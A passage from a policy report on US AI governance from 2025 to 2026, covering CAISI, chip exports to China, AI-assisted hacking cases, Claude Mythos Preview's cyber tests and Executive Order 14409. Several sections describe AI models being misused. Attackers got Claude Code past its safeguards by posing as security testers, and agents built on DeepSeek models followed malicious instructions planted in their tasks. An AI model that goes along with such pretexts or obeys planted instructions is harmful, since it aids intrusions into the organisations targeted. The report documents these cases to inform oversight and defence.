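The White House gave CAISI these tasks seven weeks after Lutnick announced, on June 3, 2025, that he was turning the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

The centre stayed at NIST and, like the institute, relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Its new tasks were mostly about foreign rivals. It would assess adversaries' models, look for hidden backdoors in them, and track their adoption. It would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. By contrast, the old institute had brought together safety institutes from several countries in November 2024 to develop common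 testing methods.

The centre's tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This narrowed the mission, since the institute had also worked on faked images and wider harms to society, which Lutnick did not mention in his statement. Focusing on risks that testers can already show also makes it harder to justify work on dangers that have not yet appeared, such as a future model that evades human control.

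Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from reducing long-term risks and towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. The centre's first months support both views. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers, doing the kind of work the institute had done, had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web for users. That month CAISI also published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that served both safety and commercial rivalry. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

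### Exporting American AI and challenging state laws

On the day he published the plan, Trump also ordered Commerce to set up an American AI export programme. Groups of companies would propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, applications and security. Commerce would choose among the proposals, and agencies would help the winners with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The White House said that failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error" that would push countries towards America's rivals.

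The programme reversed the reasoning of the Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials had written out of concern that too much computing power would leave the United States and its closest allies. Trump's officials worried instead that too few countries would buy American. Both administrations wanted foreign data centres to meet American security standards, but Trump's officials settled the terms case by case. In November 2025, for example, Commerce allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each.

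State governments had begun to regulate AI while Congress had not, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. On December 11 Trump signed an order against what he regarded as a patchwork of state regimes. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked for a draft federal law to override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order's effect depended on the courts, the threat to withhold funding, and Congress. Later that month New York's governor signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

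### The H20: a ban, a reversal and a share of the revenue

The administration's chip policy towards China was strict at first. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, which the company had designed to fit under Biden's thresholds. According to Nvidia, officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

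Three months later, after lobbying by Huang, officials promised to grant the licences. Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology and would sell them only its fourth-best chip. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales in return for the licences. He said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

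Lawyers immediately questioned the arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. The deal also weakened the security case for the controls, since giving the Treasury a share does not make the chips any less dangerous to sell.

Beijing made the legal question less urgent by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20. At the end of July, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip contained backdoors, partly because members of Congress had proposed putting location trackers in exported chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

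### The H200 decision and what reached China

In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same computing power, which is more than three times the threshold BIS set in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026) put the H200 at around six times the power of the H20. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

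In January 2026 BIS began judging each application individually instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions BIS attached: exports could not reduce the supply available to American customers, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers, buyers had to screen their own users, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

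That last condition also gave the government a way to collect its share, now 25 per cent. The chips, made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government charges a tariff when they enter the country. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes. But Chinese officials feared that someone might plant vulnerabilities in the chips while they were there, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

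Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reported, from records a House committee released in November 2026, that chipmakers asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies between December and May. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. Nvidia could sell 75,000 each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD had approvals of similar size.

If each chip matches an H100, those licences cover about 17 times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical middle-group country over three years. They also cover more than four times the number of AI chips that Kessler had said Huawei could make in 2025.

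The approvals raised doubts about how well BIS had checked the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) noted. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* quoted Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the committee, as saying that BIS had also approved sales to two fake companies that officials believed were fronts for smuggling.

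Beijing then held up most of the deliveries. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report summarised in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the H200 and related chips in the quarter to October 25, which is about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

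By the arithmetic used earlier, a company with 75,000 H200s could train a model at the 10^26 threshold in about 39 days, while one with 10,000 would need about 290. On November 17, Nvidia told investors it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

### Would sales keep China dependent or make it stronger?

Huang argues that Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which then earns the money and experience to catch up. Officials came to share part of this view. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they concluded that selling older chips while holding back the newest could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead. Kessler said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The best evidence for selling is that Huawei's chips improved after 2022 and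 Nvidia lost its entire share of the Chinese market during the freeze. But Beijing had been trying to build its own chip industry since well before the controls, so the controls cannot be the only cause of these changes.

Opponents reply that China lacks computing power, so every chip sold helps it train models and run them for both military and consumer use. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* reported that Democrats in Congress called the H200 decision a huge mistake on these grounds. The requests for 3.4 million chips and Liang's complaint support their argument. So does the fact that leading Chinese laboratories had found ways to use banned Blackwell chips outside China, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*.

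The dispute is over whether an Nvidia sale takes a customer from Huawei. In the short run it probably does not. Kessler's estimate implied that Huawei could sell Chinese buyers every AI chip its factories could make. While that lasts, each H200 sold to China adds to the country's total computing power and takes almost no sales from Huawei. The case for sales gets stronger once Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, because developers used to Nvidia's software would then have a reason to refuse Huawei's chips.

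Beijing's refusals suggest that Chinese officials also think imports would hold back domestic chipmakers, as Huang has been saying. They also show why the strategy may fail, since a government that fears dependence can stop its companies from buying. Officials have considered letting companies import H200s only if they also buy Chinese chips, which would give China more computing power without making it dependent on imports.

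### Congress tries to take the decision back

Members of both parties have tried to limit chip sales to China by law. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia and the White House had it removed from that year's defence bill.

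Banks then sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose House version passed the Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill, as introduced, would have made Commerce notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, so that Congress could block them by joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually have needed a two-thirds majority to stop a sale he wanted.

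In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and signed a new order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In May the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to much of the world, two days before companies had to start complying. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, called for less regulation and faster data center construction, but also for stronger enforcement of chip export controls. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China.

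By December 3 the congressional leaders and committee chairs whose consent was needed had agreed to put three measures in the annual defence bill:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act now contains an outright ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland reported that it would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues had described an earlier text as permanent.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or checking where they are.
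- The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict chipmaking machines as tightly as the United States does. Negotiators softened its ban on servicing machines already in China into a licence requirement.

In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had suggested changes to the bills without endorsing them. The ban would mostly write Trump's own policy into law, since he already opposes selling Blackwells to China, and it appears to leave room for further H200 licences. Its main effect would be to prevent Trump from reversing that policy, whether on his own or at Huang's urging. The bill still has to pass both chambers.

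## August 2025 to May 2026: evidence that advanced models help hackers

While Trump administration officials argued over which chips China could buy, American AI companies found hackers among their customers. The companies' reports on these hackers, and tests of an unusually capable model in April 2026, did much to persuade the administration that it should have access to new models before their public release, despite its commitment to light regulation.

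### Hackers with ordinary accounts

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's tool for writing software and running commands, to steal data and extort money. The model helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen files, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic wrote that the scheme had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The Japan Times (2025) reported the figure of 17 but omitted "potentially".

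Other cases from August are more direct evidence on whether AI turns unskilled people into hackers. North Korean operatives used Claude to win and keep remote programming jobs at technology companies, and Anthropic judged that they could not do basic technical work without it. The company also found people with few technical skills developing ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, which it said would once have taken years of training. Anthropic inferred how skilled these people were from what they typed, and someone who asks a model for help with everything may still be able to do some of it alone.

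In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators got the model to help by posing as security firms testing their clients' defences. In the ten days after it noticed the operation, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified the affected organisations.

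Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. That figure measures effort and is weak evidence of skill. In one of the company's examples, the model worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The operator contributed at most 14 per cent of the working time, but had chosen the target and decided whether to go ahead.

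Claude also made mistakes. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The group relied almost entirely on standard open-source security tools, which Claude ran. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, so it could not tell how much the group did by other means.

### What outside researchers doubted

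Many security researchers thought Anthropic had oversold the case. Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that help others check their systems for the same intruder, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator alarmed by the news that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. China's Foreign Ministry replied that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

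Beaumont's complaint is the most serious, because without such traces nobody outside Anthropic and the authorities it informed could confirm who the attackers were or how many break-ins succeeded. The objection about motive is weaker. Anthropic gains if people think its models are powerful, and strict rules might hurt smaller rivals more, but it was also admitting that a hostile state had persuaded its model to bypass the company's safeguards.

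Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly accepted the basic account but questioned how autonomous the attack was. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen thought existing software and scripts could have been similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but was worried that the model had largely organised them. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was probably exaggerated but still saw much lower barriers to spying.

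The group's decision to use the model is some evidence that the model helped. A state-sponsored group presumably had its own tools and staff, but it chose a foreign company's service even though the company could watch its requests. It may only have been experimenting, but running an operation against 30 targets suggests that the model saved it real work.

### What Google and OpenAI saw

Other developers initially reported less dramatic misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, reported no evidence that the company's models gave attackers new offensive abilities. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024, including hackers, scammers and propagandists, and said they "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, added that some abusive users used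 different companies' models at different stages of their work. A developer's own records may therefore show only part of an operation.

Google reached a similar view that month. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that hackers working for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using Google's Gemini model to research targets, write deceptive emails and fix code. The group had not yet seen state hackers gain "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

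By May 11, Google had identified the first case in which it believed AI had helped criminals develop a zero-day exploit, meaning code that attacks a flaw the software's maker does not know about. In that month's edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google reported high confidence that an AI model, though probably not Gemini, had helped them find the flaw and write the code. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a mass scale against a popular open-source administration tool.

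Google based its judgement partly on the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Style is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. To support the claim that a model found it, Google argued that the flaw was a logic error, a type that language models are good at noticing and older scanning tools tend to miss.

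The exploit bypassed only the second step of a login, so an attacker would still have needed a valid username and password. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own errors probably hindered their use of it. Google said its early discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. The software's maker fixed the flaw.

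### Claude Mythos Preview

Test scores were rising much faster than the threat reports suggested. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test in which the contestant must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

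On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. The company gave three examples, all since patched:

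- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem;
- several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that the model combined so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

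The Linux example is the most relevant to marginal risk because combining several minor flaws into a working attack has usually required an expert.

The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. It estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

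With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts in May, but with so few attempts that rise could be chance. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the kind of systems that run industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. This is firmer evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that simulation before.

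The simulations were also easier than a real attack. The institute told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, while a real intruder has to get in first. No defenders were watching, the networks lacked common security software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but that the tests could not show whether it could beat a well-defended one.

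However, the model's results were still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), so an attacker who could pay for more might get better results than the scores show. At Anthropic's prices for participants, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discounts. A skilled human might cost no more for 20 hours of work. The model's main advantages for an attacker in April were therefore that it supplied expertise without the need to recruit an expert and that many copies could work at once.

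The institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and, soon after, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" that pace.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used its lead over rivals to let defenders patch first. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

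In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22, Anthropic reported that the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The increase suggests a large gain in capability, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

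Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The company's figures show how much work remained after the model flagged a problem.

| Open-source flaws, by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked so far by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real flaws | 1,587 |
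| Found to be both real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| High or critical flaws patched | 75 |

About 91 per cent of the checked findings were real, but human reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating only 62 per cent of the time. Some of the 530 reports were sent unchecked because maintainers had asked to receive them directly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said many patches were still to come, since maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published.

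About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Of 26,153 findings, the ledger listed 202 as fixed, and only about a tenth had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

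Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten findings were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is a poor test, because the 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries were 9 per cent of the 2,736 in the ledger, close to the error rate Anthropic had reported. More may prove wrong as maintainers review the rest. The severity gap is a stronger criticism, since Anthropic's most widely quoted totals depend on the model's own ratings.

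The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. The British tests do not settle whether Mythos is better at finding flaws, because they measured how well models carry out an attack. Mythos Preview could be clearly ahead at attacks but only slightly ahead at finding flaws in code.

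On June 2, the day Trump signed his executive order on reviewing models before release, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the additions included operators and suppliers in power, water, healthcare and communications. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and said that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later.

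### Officials react

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. The group included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risk from Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems.

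Anthropic published no examples specific to banks. The closest was a browser flaw that would let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. But banks use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, and regulators worried that many banks could fail at once. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was separate from the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which was then in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Canada's central bank held a similar meeting that Friday.

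Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He said the bankers had already been in town and Bessent was right to brief them, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). In another interview he said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had given a different reason: it still needed safeguards to block the model's most dangerous answers, though it also said it had been talking to officials. If Hassett was right, the government was influencing the timing of a release about two months before it had a formal process for that.

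On June 22, the leaders of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They told company boards to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can reach important ones and rehearse their response to a break-in, though they admitted that none of this advice was new.

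The agencies published no cases or figures, so their warning mainly shows how seriously five governments took the threat. They urged defenders to use AI and did not call for restricting who could use the models. Ten days earlier, a Commerce Department order had cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for citizens of the other four countries also.

### Biological misuse

The public evidence on biological misuse comes from tests and trials, not from attacks that a developer caught in progress. In the summer of 2025, four American developers disclosed that their models knew a great deal about biology, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their safeguards that year as a precaution, though neither had established that its models could help a beginner cause serious harm. In a randomised trial that summer, the research organisation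 Active Site gave 153 beginners a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The AI group was no more likely to finish the whole series. Few people in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it tested models that are now more than a year old. The evidence for added risk is therefore weaker than in hacking, where a model can carry out much of the attack itself.

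### New abilities or faster work?

In most of the attacks documented up to May 2026, hackers used AI to do familiar things faster and against more targets. The Chinese group used common tools, the state hackers Google described got help with research and code, and OpenAI saw nothing it considered new. On a narrow view of marginal risk, AI added little in these cases, since the same people could have carried out the same attacks without it.

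That view leaves out volume. Suppose one organisation in ten has defences weak enough for a given group to get in. If the group has time to attack three organisations a month, it will usually get into none. If a model lets it attack 30 with the same skill and methods, it should get into about three. Speed also matters when a flaw becomes public, because attackers and defenders then race to reach unpatched systems.

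There is less evidence that models give people abilities they did not have before. The unskilled ransomware developers Anthropic described and Google's zero-day case both suggest that they do, but each case depends on a company's interpretation of what customers typed or how code was written. Mythos Preview is stronger evidence, because an independent institute watched it complete a long attack that earlier models could not. But the attack was on a practice network and Anthropic had limited access to the model, so the danger the tests measured was still mostly in the future.

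If comparable models were six to twelve months away, withholding one model could only delay the danger, so the case for early government access differs from the case for a permanent ban. The delay was useful to the extent that defenders repaired their software in the meantime. Large companies that fix their own code did so quickly. In three weeks, customers of a scanning tool that Anthropic built on one of its public models patched more than 2,100 flaws. Volunteers who maintain free software were much slower, and by late May they had fixed only one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

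## June 2, 2026: the executive order on voluntary review before release

By spring 2026 CAISI was already testing frontier models before their release, with their developers' consent. On May 5 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

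Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing that version shows what the model could do for someone who had stolen its weights or found a thorough jailbreak, but not how well the safeguards would work against ordinary customers. Testers from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

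CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. NIST's count shows that such testing had become routine, but not how thorough it was, and NIST did not name the models or describe the results. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, noted that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the security agencies' classified information or hacking expertise, so those agencies' help probably mattered a good deal.

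The centre was also in some disorder. Its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whose superiors pushed him out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Days after the announcement, CAISI staff were told to take it off NIST's website and did so without being given a reason, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

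### The dispute over who would test, and on what terms

Anthropic's Mythos Preview had convinced many officials that these agreements were not enough. In early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models, according to a New York Times report summarised in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On May 6 Hassett said models that create security risks should be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Taken literally, this would have been a licensing system, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before it can be sold. Wiles replied the same day that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". By May 8 officials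 were drafting an order that did not require government approval, according to Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026).

Some officials had wanted milder requirements. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported that they had considered a draft requiring companies to give the government early access to new models. Others wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. Neither idea was an FDA for AI, because officials can examine a model without having the power to block its release.

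TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, described three camps. David Sacks, an investor who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March, wanted light regulation so that American companies could compete with China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos to keep China from getting them. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models.

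Agencies also competed for the work. The Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, proposed a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Next Web. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating with spy agencies and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent had complained privately that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. From late April Cairncross's office discussed the text with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under non-disclosure agreements, but the order skipped the usual review by other agencies.

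### The cancelled signing on May 21

The draft that reached Trump would have let companies give the government access to a model for up to 90 days. The White House had invited technology executives to a May 21 signing ceremony, and some were already travelling when Trump called it off. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

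Sacks had told the drafters earlier that week that he could live with the order, though he wanted a shorter window. He then raised several objections with Trump, and *Silicon override* (2026), an account based on unnamed officials and others, also gave the drafters' answers:

- Sacks said reviews would slow innovation and could cost the United States the race. Some officials answered that China could use the new models for attacks if nobody reviewed them first.
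- He said companies would have to delay small updates. The drafters replied that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not wait.
- He said a voluntary scheme could become compulsory in practice, and that a later administration could abuse it. The drafters replied that the order would not bind a later president anyway.

That last answer is legally correct but only partly meets the objection. A later president could write a stricter order from scratch, as Biden did, but this would be easier if the government already had a classified test, staff to run it and companies used to submitting their models.

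Delay was also a drawback. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the order but conceded that participating companies would release models later than others. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who had counted six model releases in three months. If models' hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as the British AI Security Institute estimated in February, it would grow by about 55 per cent during a 90-day review and 16 per cent during a 30-day one. The delay could be shorter than the review, because a developer can run its own final tests at the same time.

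Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, all spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Silicon override* placed the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg later on Thursday, after Trump had announced the postponement. Musk said he had spoken to Trump only after the decision and did not know what was in the order. The evidence for Sacks's role is stronger because the accounts agree on it. The industry was divided. Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary system. Musk's xAI had agreed to CAISI's tests two weeks earlier.

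Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told officials that they could not put it off forever, because models were becoming more powerful. Trump approved a revised text on Monday night, June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

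Sacks had got the window cut to 30 days, though some in the industry had asked for 14. The only other notable change from the draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* gave the Secretary of Commerce a formal place in the consultations, above the director of NIST. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks had also pushed for a sentence against mandatory licensing, but the May draft already contained that sentence word for word. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) quoted Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, who concluded that Sacks had "won the battle of delaying the executive order" but "lost the war".

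### The text of Executive Order 14409

In section 2 of the order, Trump gave agencies 30 days to begin strengthening the defences of military, intelligence and civilian federal networks. He also told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" by July 2, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Companies can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws to avoid duplicate work, confirm that the flaws are real, and get patches out in order of urgency.

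The third job is the hardest, as the patching backlog in Project Glasswing had shown. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, co-written with Nguyen, Ferren writes that finding flaws is often the easy part for defenders, while volunteers, school districts and water plants struggle to fix them. The Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for clearinghouse money in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some people in the industry also questioned why the Treasury should lead it when CISA and NIST usually handle software flaws. One likely reason is that Bessent had taken charge of much of the response to Mythos.

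**The benchmark and the threshold (section 3(a)).** By August 1 the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking ability, after consulting the White House and Commerce. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final determination. On a strict reading, the order lets him choose the threshold but does not say who applies it to a particular model. Commentators generally assume that he does.

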